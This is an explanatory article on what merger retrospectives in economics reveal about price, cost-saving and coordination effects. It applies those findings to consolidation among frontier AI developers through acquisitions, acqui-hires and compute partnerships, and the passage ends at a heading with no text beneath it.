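# What merger retrospectives suggest about consolidation among frontier AI developers

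## What is a merger retrospective, and what counts as consolidation among AI developers?

A merger retrospective is a study that compares what happened after two companies combined with an estimate of what would have happened had they stayed separate. Most examine prices, and some examine quality, product variety, research or the merged firm's costs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger review with the Department of Justice, lists thirty by its own economists, beginning with a 1984 study of two mergers in the microfilm industry. Academic economists have written many more.

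The companies that build the most capable AI models have started to combine through takeovers, mass hirings and long contracts for computing power. Most of these deals are only a few years old, so nearly everything economists know about how mergers turn out comes from other industries.

### A forecast and a check on it

US law forbids an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the agencies review most deals worth more than $133.9 million before they close, according to a briefing by the law firm Torys, *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). The word "may" makes merger review a forecast. Officials must decide before the companies combine, when nobody can observe the higher prices that critics fear or the savings that the companies promise. García Pabón (2025) points out in *Efficiencies in merger control*, a background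 note for the OECD, that the harms and the benefits are both uncertain.

A merger retrospective compares what was predicted about a merger with what happened afterward. The FTC's economists say they do retrospectives to learn whether the agency has been letting too many harmful mergers through, and to test the tools economists use for prediction. One study measured price changes after 28 hospital mergers and compared them with what various screening methods would have predicted. The newer screens did better than the traditional measures of market concentration.

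Merger retrospectives can change what agencies do. In the early 2000s, the FTC began a series of retrospectives on hospital mergers, after a period in which it and the Department of Justice had largely stopped challenging them in court. The FTC won two federal injunctions in hospital cases between 1997 and 2007, and thirteen between 2008 and 2018. It calls this evidence only suggestive, since nobody knows how enforcement would have gone without the studies.

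Retrospectives can cover only completed mergers, so they leave out the deals that agencies blocked, which were presumably among the worst. According to the FTC, most retrospectives cover mergers between competitors and measure price changes over a short period. Effects on research or productivity may take longer to appear, and far fewer studies have measured them.

### How a retrospective works

In an invented example, two ferry companies that sail the same strait merge. A car ticket cost $100 the year before the merger and $112 the year after. The $12 rise alone is weak evidence that the merger raised prices, because fuel or wages may have gone up for every ferry in the country. So a researcher looks for a comparison group, such as routes elsewhere that neither company sails, and finds that tickets there rose from $90 to $97.

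| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged companies | $100 | $112 | +$12 |
| Comparison routes | $90 | $97 | +$7 |
| Estimated effect of the merger | | | +$5 |

The $7 represents the price increase that would have happened without the merger. Subtracting it from $12 leaves $5, or 5% of the old price, as the effect of the merger. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups' prices would have changed by the same amount without the merger, even if they started at different levels.

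Nobody can observe that directly, and the estimate depends on what "in step" means. If prices would have risen by the same number of dollars, the merger added $5. If they would have risen by the same percentage, the merged companies' ticket would have reached about $107.80 without the merger, which then added only $4.20. Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto (2025), in *Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers*, list two further assumptions, that prices did not shift early because people expected the merger and that the merger did not affect the comparison group. If the other ferries raised their fares because the merged company did, the $7 already includes part of the merger's effect, and $5 is too low.

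Data from Aryal and colleagues show that a merger's estimated effect can depend heavily on which customers the researcher counts as affected. Across four US airline mergers between 2008 and 2013, the average fare rose by $11.73 on routes where the merging airlines had competed and by $3.26 on routes unaffected by the mergers, a gap of $8.47. But on the routes where both airlines had flown nonstop, the average fare rose by only $3.04, slightly less than on the unaffected routes. These are raw averages, and the results of their regressions are less clear-cut.

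### What a price change can hide

A *horizontal* deal joins competitors, like the two ferry companies. A *vertical* deal joins a supplier and its customer, such as a ferry company and the port it sails from. The usual worry about horizontal deals is *market power*, a firm's ability to keep its price above the competitive level or its quality below it.

Economists often gauge market power by comparing the price with *marginal cost*, the cost of serving one more customer. If carrying one more car costs a ferry company $80 and the ticket is $100, the gap is 25% of the cost (the *markup*) or 20% of the price (the *margin*). A large markup doesn't prove wrongdoing, because the company also has to cover *fixed costs*, such as the cost of the ship, which stay the same however many cars it carries.

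For an AI developer, training a model is a fixed cost and computing the answer to one more question is a marginal cost. The distinction is less clear when a developer commits to computing capacity in advance, because the bill for that capacity doesn't rise and fall with demand. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contracts for much of its capacity this way. It spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The share fell because revenue grew faster than the bill.

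An *efficiency* is a cost saving or product improvement that a merger is said to bring. García Pabón notes that lower taxes do not qualify, because they only move money from the government to the company. *Pass-through* is the share of a cost change that shows up in the price. If the ferry saves $4 a car and cuts the ticket by $2, pass-through is 50%.

A company sets its price by weighing what one more sale brings in against what that sale costs, so a merger that lowers marginal cost gives it a reason to charge less. Savings in fixed costs, such as a smaller head office, mostly do not have this effect. García Pabón compares two parcel delivery cases. In 2013 the European Commission prohibited a merger between UPS and TNT. It had rejected most of the claimed savings, largely because they were in fixed costs such as administration. Two years later it reviewed FedEx's purchase of TNT. Most of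 the savings claimed in that case were in variable costs such as fuel, pick-up and delivery, and the Commission accepted them and approved the deal.

Aryal and colleagues show how these pieces add up to the number that a retrospective produces:

price effect = (change in marginal cost × pass-through) + effect of changed conduct

"Conduct" here means how hard the firms compete. The $5 rise in ferry fares could have come entirely from weaker competition, with no savings from the merger. Or the merger could have saved $4 a car, half of which reached customers, while weaker competition added $7. The difference-in-differences estimate is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a model of demand and costs, which requires extra assumptions.

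### Williamson's trade-off

The oldest problem in the field is that a merger can raise market power and lower costs at once. *Economies as an Antitrust Defense* (Williamson, 1968) gives the standard statement of it. The US Supreme Court had recently held that cost savings could not excuse an otherwise illegal merger. Williamson, an economist, thought the savings had to be weighed against the increase in market power, and he worked out how to do it.

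On the loss side, a higher price drives some customers away, and the value they would have got from buying is gone. On the gain side, the company makes everything it still sells more cheaply. The merger comes out ahead, on Williamson's approximation, when

proportional fall in average cost > ½ × *k* × *η* × (proportional rise in price)²

Here *η* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, and *k* is the ratio of price to average cost before the merger, which is one if the firms had no market power then. If *k* is one and the price rises by 20%, a cost saving of 4% is enough to offset the harm when the elasticity is 2, and 2% is enough when it is 1.

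Those figures are so small because Williamson's calculation counts the extra money customers pay as neither loss nor gain. When the price of a $100 product rises to $120, people who keep buying it lose $20 on each purchase, but the owners receive that $20. Anyone who cares mainly about customers will want a much stricter test, and García Pabón reports that many jurisdictions require that buyers in the affected market not end up worse off.

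Williamson also qualified this result. Companies can often achieve the same savings later by growing, so the merger brings only a few years of lower costs but a lasting loss of competition. Suppose the yearly savings start at three times the yearly harm. At a discount rate of 10%, the merger is worth allowing only if the companies would have needed more than about four years to achieve those savings separately. If the savings are only twice the harm, the threshold rises to about seven years. The objection is strongest where demand is growing, because a firm can then expand without first displacing a rival, and demand for AI is growing very fast.

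Under the US guidelines in the Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened*, companies that defend a merger by claiming it will make them more efficient must show, with verifiable evidence, that the benefit depends on the merger and will soon prevent the loss of competition. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp writes that if the government predicts a 3% price rise, the savings have to reverse all of it.

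### The frontier developers and their backers

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. An August 2026 survey of the American industry, TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* (roughly, "Four in power, four fates"), names four giants: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In late November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems too narrow while Google's Gemini models are in contention. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and Mistral in France, also train large general-purpose models. Whether they count as frontier developers depends on how close to the highest capability a company's models must be.

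Google can fund its models from its other businesses, and xAI is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outsiders. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

Microsoft, OpenAI's best-known backer, held about 27% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026). Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. It later kept only a right of first refusal, which it then gave up. OpenAI has also raised money from investors such as Thrive Capital and is building capacity through Stargate, a data-centre project backed by SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

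Anthropic's arrangements are more complicated. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that it has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, and must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers are also among its shareholders and lenders. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, Amazon caps its stake at 12%, and the chip company Broadcom helps finance the chips that Anthropic rents.

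A simple count of AI labs doesn't show the ties between companies. Google competes with Anthropic while also selling it computing power and funding it, and Microsoft supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Three forms of consolidation

In a *full acquisition*, one company takes over all of another. SpaceX's merger with xAI is the example among the four American labs. It left the number of labs unchanged because SpaceX was not a frontier lab.

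An *acqui-hire* is a deal made mainly to hire a company's staff. The term once described the rescue of failed startups. In the newer version, as Torys describes it, the buyer hires away the core team and takes a non-exclusive licence to the technology, which still belongs to what is effectively a shell company. Microsoft's deal with the AI startup Inflection is an example.

A *compute partnership* is a long-term deal in which a cloud, chip or data-centre company supplies an AI developer with computing power, often along with taking a *minority stake*, a shareholding too small to give outright control. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic is an example of such a deal. These deals are vertical in form, but a supplier that trains its own models is also a competitor.

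Competition law applies much more easily to the first form than to the other two. Vaithyanathan counts eight deals between leading AI labs and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. According to Vaithyanathan, the authorities placed nearly all of them outside merger law, usually because no company had gained control of another. Vaithyanathan thinks this approach misses how power accumulates in the industry, but concedes that a test broad enough to cover it would also cover ordinary investment.

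Looser forms of consolidation are also harder to study. A full acquisition has a closing date, so a researcher can compare the periods before and after it. But Microsoft and OpenAI have revised the terms of their partnership several times, and it is unclear which of those dates a retrospective should treat as the merger.

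## What happened to prices after past mergers?

The best-known summary of American merger retrospectives is *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, a 2015 book by the economist John Kwoka. It collects academic economists' estimates of how completed mergers, joint ventures and other deals between competitors affected prices. On average, the mergers in the collection raised prices by about 7.2%.

Kwoka concluded that the FTC and the Department of Justice were letting far too many harmful mergers through. He also thought they accepted weak remedies (conditions meant to preserve competition, such as the sale of a brand or a factory). In Equitable Growth's *U.S. antitrust and competition policy amid the new merger wave* (2017), he called for a stronger presumption against mergers in already concentrated industries.

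### The dispute over Kwoka's average

Two FTC economists, Vita and Osinski, disagreed, arguing in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* that the collection could not support conclusions about merger policy as a whole. They were defending their own agency's record, but their objections are serious. Kwoka replied, and in a 2018 rejoinder, *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, Vita again criticised the sample's size, construction and composition.

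Economists don't pick mergers to study at random. For *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, Ashenfelter and Hosken deliberately chose five consumer-product mergers that had looked especially problematic for the agencies. Four led to some price increases, and the fifth had little effect. Ashenfelter and Hosken presented their result as an upper bound on the price effects of completed mergers. An average of many such studies will overstate the effect of the typical merger, and more so if journal editors prefer striking results.

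Vita and Osinski also objected to the weighting. Suppose one study finds a price rise of 20%, give or take 15 points, and another finds a rise of 1%, give or take one point. The plain average is 10.5%. The usual method in meta-analysis weights each estimate by its precision and gives about 1.1%. Weighting by precision also has a weakness here, because different mergers have different effects and the most precise estimates may come from industries with good data.

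Kwoka partly addressed the selection problem by suggesting that economists tend to study mergers that attracted attention because the agencies nearly challenged them. If so, 7.2% is a reasonable guide to the worst mergers that the agencies allow, but not to the average merger. Checking this required a study that didn't select mergers for being interesting.

### Every large deal in the supermarket

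*Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) examines price changes after mergers in packaged consumer goods, such as canned soup, shampoo and beer. It covers every US deal from 2006 to 2017 worth more than $280 million between companies with competing products. The figures changed considerably between drafts. The main results below come from the final version, published in the American Economic Review in August 2026.

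The study covers 47 deals. Companies often compete in several products, so the economists treat each product market as a separate merger, for a total of 129, according to *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, a summary from the Kogod School of Business at Stillerman's university.

The prices come from checkout scanners in tens of thousands of shops. For each product in each metropolitan area, the economists used the two years before the merger to estimate a trend and a seasonal pattern. They projected both forward and compared the result with actual prices in the two years after the merger. If a jar of sauce sold for $4.00 at the time of the merger and its price had been rising 1% a year, the projected price a year later is $4.04. If the jar actually sells for $4.20, the estimated effect of the merger is a price increase of about 4%.

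Unlike the ferry example, this design has no comparison group. Many earlier researchers compared the merging companies' products with rival brands, but rivals often change their own prices in response to a merger. Comparing a product's price with its own past prices avoids that problem but assumes that the old trend would have continued. As a check, the economists also used cities where the merging companies had less than 2% of sales as a comparison group. That comparison can understate the effect, because a company that saves money nationally may cut its prices in those cities too. It also excludes mergers between companies that sell everywhere.

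Large mergers in this sector changed prices by an average of −0.5% to 1.1%, depending on the method. This is far below Kwoka's 7.2%, which suggests that the FTC economists were right about selection.

The effects varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 to 7.6 percentage points. If the average and standard deviation are each in the middle of their ranges and the effects follow a bell curve, about one merger in five would raise prices by more than 5%, and nearly as many would cut them by more than 5%. Some of this variation is statistical noise, but when the economists corrected for noise in their 2023 draft, the spread shrank only slightly.

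The spread of price changes matters more for merger policy than the average, because an agency reviews one deal at a time and can block the harmful ones while allowing the rest. The average also combines gains and losses that fall on different people, so cheaper shampoo after one merger doesn't compensate a shopper who pays 6% more for pet food after another.

### How large a price rise the agencies tolerate

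Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, following an argument by the economist Dennis Carlton, say that a small average price change is not evidence of strict enforcement. If most of the mergers that companies propose are harmless, the average will be close to zero even when the agencies approve everything. The marginal merger, the worst one that officials knowingly let through, shows how strict they are.

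Officials may approve a merger because they underestimate how much it will raise prices, so the largest price rise among approved mergers doesn't necessarily reveal the most they would knowingly allow. The economists therefore built a model in which officials start with an expectation based on market shares, then investigate and obtain an imperfect estimate of the price effect. Officials combine the two and challenge the merger if the result is above some threshold. Suppose they expect a 2% rise based on market shares, estimate a 10% rise after investigating, and both figures are equally reliable. Their combined estimate would be 6%, so they would challenge the merger if their threshold were 5% and allow it if the threshold were 7%.

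The economists then looked for the threshold and the forecasting error that best fit the record of approvals, challenges and later prices. They estimate that the agencies act as if they challenge mergers that they expect to raise prices by more than 4.8% to 6.3%. The 2023 draft put the threshold at 8% to 9%, so the estimate is sensitive to how the price effects are measured. It also depends on few challenges, with the draft counting ten, of which six ended in remedies and four in withdrawn deals.

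Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which Hovenkamp reads as requiring savings to cancel out even a 3% price rise. In practice, agencies would usually not have challenged a merger expected to raise prices by that much. The model's threshold also reflects the expense of lawsuits and the risk of losing them, so it doesn't show that officials thought such a rise acceptable.

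Kwoka's average of 7.2% is somewhat above this range, which is roughly what we would expect if academic studies concentrate on borderline mergers and journals favour large effects. The two findings are therefore easier to reconcile than their averages suggest.

Bhattacharya and his co-authors also estimated that if the agencies were stricter, prices would be lower and fewer price-raising mergers would go through. The agencies would block hardly any additional mergers that lower prices, because the current threshold is so far above zero. Officials with a 5% threshold would block a merger that was going to cut prices by 3% only if their forecast were wrong by more than eight percentage points. The main drawback is that the agencies would have to bring many more cases. These estimates are fairly strong evidence for stricter review of consumer-goods mergers, provided that the agencies get the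 staff to do it.

### What happened to sales

A merger can also hurt customers without raising prices, for example if the company stops selling a product they liked. The 2023 draft has some evidence of this. On average, the merging companies sold 7.1% less after the merger, although their prices barely changed. They also cut the number of brands they sold nationally by 4.4%.

Some of the lost sales came from shops that stopped carrying the products. In the mergers with the deepest cuts, the merged company lost 38% of the shops that only the acquired company had supplied, compared with 12% of those that both companies had supplied. The economists suspect that some negotiations with retailers broke down.

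*A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation* (Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl, 2026) shows that, in a standard model of competition between companies with many products, a merger benefits consumers if and only if it raises the merging companies' combined revenue. Revenue reflects changes in quality and product range as well as price, because customers shift their spending toward whatever has become better value. By this test, flat prices with 7% lower sales suggest a loss for consumers on average. But the change in sales varies enormously from merger to merger, and some companies outside the food business may have moved their sales to other kinds of shops, which the scanner data would record as a fall.

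### A market where mergers did little harm

*Does Banking Consolidation Harm Households?* (Brunetti, Harris and Spyridopoulos, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, looked at 5,000 bank mergers over nearly three decades. It combined mortgage contracts with credit and repayment records for 44 million loans. It found no change after the mergers in mortgage rates, the share of applications banks approved, or how often borrowers fell behind on payments.

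Their explanation is that borrowers still had plenty of choice. The average county had more than 100 active mortgage lenders in every quarter after a merger. If a merged bank had tried to charge more, its customers could easily have gone elsewhere.

The result covers only mortgages. Bank customers also need branches and small-business loans, for which distance matters more, and other research has found that bank mergers lead to branch closings. Still, the result draws on 5,000 mergers, far more than most retrospectives cover, and is good evidence that consolidation by itself need not raise prices. It is weaker evidence about markets with only a few sellers, such as frontier AI.

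### How well concentration predicts price rises

The standard measure of concentration is the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares in percentage points. If four companies have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, it becomes 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. The increase is twice the product of the two merging shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. A merger of two mortgage lenders with 1% each would add only 2 points.

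There is a good reason to expect the increase to predict price rises. When a company raises a price, it loses some customers, and the *diversion ratio* is the share of those customers who switch to a particular rival product. After a merger with that rival, the company keeps their business, so raising the price costs it less. Suppose that departing customers spread themselves over the remaining companies in proportion to market share. In the example, the company with 20% would lose 10/80 of its departing customers, or 12.5%, to the company with 10%. In the other direction the figure is 20/90, or about 22%. For small shares, the sum of the two ratios is approximately

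*s*₁ + *s*₂ + 2*s*₁*s*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the merging companies' shares, written as fractions. The last term is the increase in the HHI on the same scale. With 0.2 and 0.1 the formula gives 34%, close to the exact 34.7%.

The supermarket mergers fit this theory. According to the Kogod School of Business's summary, prices rose more when the merging companies had a larger combined share and when the merger added more to the HHI. In the 2023 draft, each extra 100 points added to the HHI went with a price effect about half a percentage point higher. The economists also found this pattern among cities affected by the same merger, with the merging companies raising prices more where the deal had added more to concentration.

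The level of the HHI after a merger predicts price increases less consistently. Within a merger, prices rose more in cities with a high HHI, but across mergers, deals in very concentrated markets tended to have smaller price effects. This is probably a selection effect, since companies propose such deals, and agencies approve them, mainly when they look unusually harmless.

US merger guidelines use both numbers. Under the 2010 version, the agencies presumed harm when a merger added more than 200 points and left the HHI above 2,500. A draft revision in 2023 lowered these figures to 100 and 1,800, the values the agencies had used in 1982. The supermarket evidence gives some support to the lower thresholds, since merging companies also raised prices in some cities that the 2010 guidelines treated as safe.

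For any single merger, though, concentration is a weak predictor. By the draft's estimate, adding 400 points would raise the expected price effect by about two percentage points. But among mergers with identical concentration figures, price effects had a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Market shares don't show whether two products are close substitutes or whether the merger will cut costs. Concentration measures were also relatively poor predictors in the FTC's study of hospital mergers.

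Economists use *merger simulations* to account for some of this missing information. They estimate how customers switch between products and what each product costs to supply, then calculate the most profitable prices for the merged company. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 101 completed consumer-goods mergers. The simulations usually predicted larger price rises than occurred, but they were better than concentration thresholds at identifying the mergers with large price changes. They therefore seem more useful for ranking mergers by risk than for forecasting the exact price rise.

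## Did the promised savings appear, and who kept them?

Prices of supermarket goods changed little on average after the mergers, which could mean that the mergers saved little or that weaker competition let the owners keep the savings.

A common summary of the research is that companies overstate the savings from mergers and that customers rarely benefit from them. These claims need different evidence. The first requires comparing the savings companies promised with those they achieved, while the second requires knowing what happened to costs as well as prices. Companies seldom publish the cost of serving one more customer.

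### Where savings appeared

Efficiency is unusually easy to measure at power plants because they turn fuel into electricity, a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever produces it, and US data record both quantities by the hour. Demirer and Karaduman (2024), in *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency?*, used these records to follow 3,515 changes in the ownership of generators between 2000 and 2023. On average, plants became about 2% more fuel-efficient after an acquisition. Fuel makes up 79% of operating costs, so the fuel savings equaled roughly 1.6% of operating costs.

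The timing of the improvement, and which plants showed it, suggest that the new owners caused it. It began about five months after the acquisition and levelled off after eighteen. Efficiency rose by 5% when a plant's direct owner changed, but not when only its ultimate parent company changed. More than half of the acquired plants had a new manager within a year, while spending on equipment did not rise, so the buyers apparently ran the same machines better. Plants that only changed managers, or in which an investor bought a minority stake, showed no comparable gain.

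Many of these deals moved a few plants from a weaker operator to a stronger one, which doesn't require two competitors to merge. But the gains were 3.9 percentage points larger when the buyer acquired plants in its own market, which is also where an acquisition is most likely to weaken competition.

Demirer and Karaduman also describe two earlier studies that found productivity gains. Braguinsky and colleagues (2015) looked at Japanese cotton mills in the early twentieth century. While their machines were running, the buyers were no more productive than the mills they bought, but they managed inventories better and kept their machines running more of the time. Productivity and profits rose at the acquired mills. Kulick (2017) found that productivity at acquired US concrete plants rose by 6%, but concrete prices still rose because the mergers had also increased market power.

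### Where they did not

Most industries don't have a standard unit of output like the kilowatt-hour, so economists often measure *revenue productivity*, the revenue a company gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. But higher prices raise revenue too. If a ferry company increases its fare from $100 to $105 and carries the same cars with the same crew and fuel, its revenue productivity rises by 5%, although it is no more efficient.

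One way to deal with this is to estimate the markup separately. Suppose that using 1% more materials lets a factory produce 0.6% more. In a fully competitive market, materials would then take up about 60% of its revenue. If they take up only 50%, the factory is charging more than its marginal cost, and the ratio of price to marginal cost is

0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2

In *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency* (2016), Blonigen and Pierce studied acquisitions of US factories using manufacturing censuses from 1997, 2002 and 2007. Markups at acquired factories rose by 15% to more than 50% of the average markup, depending on the comparison group. Productivity did not change significantly.

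Companies don't choose their targets at random, so Blonigen and Pierce compared the acquired factories with several other groups, including factories whose announced sale fell through and factories that were bought a few years later. The results held up in these comparisons. They also looked for savings outside the individual factory, but found little sign that buyers moved production to their better factories, closed the worse ones or cut jobs in administration.

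This is the best evidence that merger savings are often small or absent, but it has limits. An average near zero can combine gains at some factories with losses at others. The censuses are five years apart, so some factories had changed hands only a year or so before the next count. Blonigen and Pierce also found some evidence of productivity gains in deals between companies in different industries.

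Hospital mergers also saved less than their supporters usually claim. Craig, Grennan and Swanson studied what hospitals pay for supplies. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, acquired hospitals paid 3% less for a group of medical devices that doctors choose themselves, while the acquirers paid slightly more. Across all supplies, a merger of two hospitals would save about half a percent.

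Even that half a percent may not be a true efficiency gain. When a hospital negotiates a lower price for a stent, money moves from the manufacturer to the hospital, but the stent takes as much work to make as before.

### How an accounting detail reverses the result

The broadest study of merger savings, *Measuring Merger Effects with Revenue Data* (Hess and Wang, 2025), covers 3,759 Spanish mergers between 1997 and 2022, each joining two companies in the same industry. It uses annual company accounts, which exist for nearly every industry. But the acquired company usually stops filing its own accounts after the merger. Its sales and costs move into the buyer's accounts, so a researcher who follows the buyer is comparing one company before the merger with two combined companies after it.

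In an invented example, the buyer is more productive than the company it acquires, and the merger then raises their combined revenue by 4%.

| | Revenue | Inputs | Revenue per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer before | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Acquired company before | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Both together before | 150 | 130 | 1.15 |
| Merged company after | 156 | 130 | 1.20 |

The two companies' combined productivity rose 4%, from 1.15 before the merger to 1.20 after it. Comparing the merged company with the buyer alone, which started at 1.25, would wrongly show a 4% drop. Hess and Wang avoided this mistake by adding together the two companies' accounts for every year before the merger.

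Without the correction, revenue productivity appeared to fall by about 2% in the first years after a merger, and markups also appeared to fall. The corrected estimates show revenue productivity rising by about 4% over eight years and markups rising by 5% to 6%, or by about 3% on a more conservative measure.

Averaging the two companies' markups incorrectly can also reverse the result. Suppose one company earns $100 using $50 of materials and the other earns $100 using $80. Their ratios of revenue to materials are 2 and 1.25, which average 1.63, but the ratio for their combined accounts is $200 ÷ $130, or 1.54. A researcher who uses the average before the merger and the combined accounts afterward will find a 5% fall even if nothing has changed. When Hess and Wang deliberately made this mistake with their own data, an increase of about 6% turned into a decrease of about 5%.

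The overall averages in the corrected figures can't show whether mergers made Spanish companies more efficient. A pure price increase raises revenue productivity and markups by the same proportion, and markups rose about as much as productivity did. Hess and Wang therefore rely on differences between industries. In food manufacturing, revenue productivity rose by nearly 5%, while one measure of markups rose by about 2% and the other showed no clear change. In wholesale trade, which had the most mergers, revenue productivity rose by 1.7%, and markups either stayed flat or fell. Price increases alone can't easily explain these results. In health care, by contrast, markups rose by 16% to 20% and productivity did not rise.

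This is reasonable evidence that many of the mergers improved how companies operated, but it is weaker than measuring fuel use. Revenue productivity can also rise because a bigger company gets lower prices from its suppliers. The markup estimates can be wrong if a merger changes how a company produces, for example by replacing purchased parts with its own labour. Computer programming, the industry in the study closest to AI, was among the ten with the most mergers, but the study has no reliable estimate for it because its companies were already following a different trend before they merged.

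The Spanish correction doesn't explain away the American result, because the census keeps a separate record for each factory even when its owner changes. Hess and Wang think the two studies differ mainly because they cover different industries, which seems plausible. Overall, savings of a few percent look fairly common, though far from universal.

### Beer: savings that reached some drinkers

In 2008 Miller and Coors, the second- and third-largest American brewers, combined their US businesses in a joint venture called MillerCoors. The case for the deal was that each company could brew its beer in the other's plants, which would save on shipping by reducing the distance trucks had to cover. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*, the Department of Justice verified the shipping savings and concluded that both companies competed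 mainly with the market leader, Anheuser-Busch, rather than with each other. It approved the deal without conditions.

The venture increased concentration more in some regions than in others, and its expected cost savings also varied by region. *Efficiencies Brewed* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2013) used these differences to separate the two effects. It estimated that the average increase in concentration raised prices by 2% and that the savings lowered them by nearly as much, so drinkers in the average region eventually paid about the same as before.

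Miller and Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Beer prices rose abruptly just after the deal, both at MillerCoors and at its competitor Anheuser-Busch. Some increase at a competitor is normal, because when one company charges more, its rivals can charge a little more without losing customers. Miller and Weinberg calculated how far prices would have moved if each brewer had simply chosen its most profitable price given what the others charged. Actual prices were 6% to 8% higher than this estimate, and markups were 17% to 18% higher.

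The likely explanation is coordination, in which companies avoid undercutting each other, with or without an explicit agreement. Before the venture, Anheuser-Busch had two large domestic rivals, and afterward it had one. *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) models the market with one brewer proposing a price increase that the others follow. The leader can raise prices only until a rival would rather undercut than follow. In the paper's simulations, mergers let the leader raise prices further, and consumers lost out even when the savings were large enough to prevent a price rise without coordination.

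The two main beer studies measure different things, though their findings seem to conflict. Ashenfelter and his co-authors compared regions, which is a poor way to detect a price increase that happens everywhere at once. Miller and Weinberg studied that kind of increase. The findings can both be right if beer prices rose across the country but rose less where shipping costs fell most. In that case, MillerCoors passed on some of its savings, but customers lost more from weaker competition than they gained. Anheuser-Busch also collected higher prices, although it had no share in the venture's shipping savings.

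The Department of Justice was therefore right about the savings and probably wrong about the prices. It had used the standard test, which was whether the merging companies would raise prices on their own. That test did not cover coordination with the market leader.

### Cough medicine: who gained and who paid

The drug companies GSK and Pfizer combined their consumer health businesses in 2019. Competition authorities in about twenty places cleared the deal. One of them, the Philippine authority, thought the merged business would gain market power in adult cough medicines but would have no greater incentive to raise prices.

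Together the two companies had about 14% of Philippine sales of cough and cold medicines. Sanofi, another multinational, had 7%, and Unilab, a local producer with lower prices, had 68%. The market was already extremely concentrated, but the merger added only about 100 points to the HHI.

Bokhari, Ennis and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated effects analysis and the assessment of efficiencies*, report what happened to prices and to Pfizer's costs.

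| | Change in marginal cost | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer products | −9.43% | −6.57% |
| GSK products | no clear fall | +3.25% |
| Sanofi products | not reported | +8.55% |
| Unilab products | not reported | no increase |

By one calculation, Pfizer's customers got all of the saving and slightly more. The 9.43% fall in cost and the 6.57% fall in price can't be compared directly, because cost is only part of the price. An earlier draft, *Merger efficiency and coordinated effects* (Bokhari, Ennis and colleagues, 2025), put Pfizer's margin before the merger at about 39%, so a medicine that sold for 100 pesos would have had a marginal cost of 61 pesos. A 9.43% fall in that cost saves 5.8 pesos, and a 6.57% fall in price gives the customer 6.6. The exact share is uncertain, since the draft put the price cut at only 4.5%.

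A deeper problem with any such figure is that nobody outside the companies saw the costs. The economists estimated how readily customers switch between medicines, calculated the margin a profit-seeking company would charge, and subtracted it from the price to get an estimated cost. If Pfizer had cut its prices for some other reason, the model would probably have recorded part of the cut as a fall in costs.

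Sanofi's 8.55% increase looks too large to be an ordinary response to GSK's 3.25%. Bokhari and his co-authors estimated how much weight the merged business and Sanofi gave to each other's profits when they set prices. Zero would mean they ignored each other's profits, and one would mean they priced as if they had the same owner. The estimate was 0.945 for Sanofi and zero for Unilab. Sanofi's estimate may be high because the company competes with GSK and Pfizer in many countries and product lines, so starting a price war in one market could be expensive in others.

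The evidence for coordination is suggestive at best. The 2026 comment describes it as consistent across several demand models, but in the 2025 draft one model gave an estimate of one and another gave zero. The size of Sanofi's increase in the draft also depended on the years included. It was about 10% with the full data and 2.1% with a shorter period around the merger.

The average buyer paid about 0.3% more, weighting the final price changes by each company's 2018 sales and assuming no change at Unilab. Pfizer passed its savings on to its buyers, but GSK's and Sanofi's buyers faced higher prices and lost slightly more in total than Pfizer's buyers gained.

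### Why a company might hide its savings

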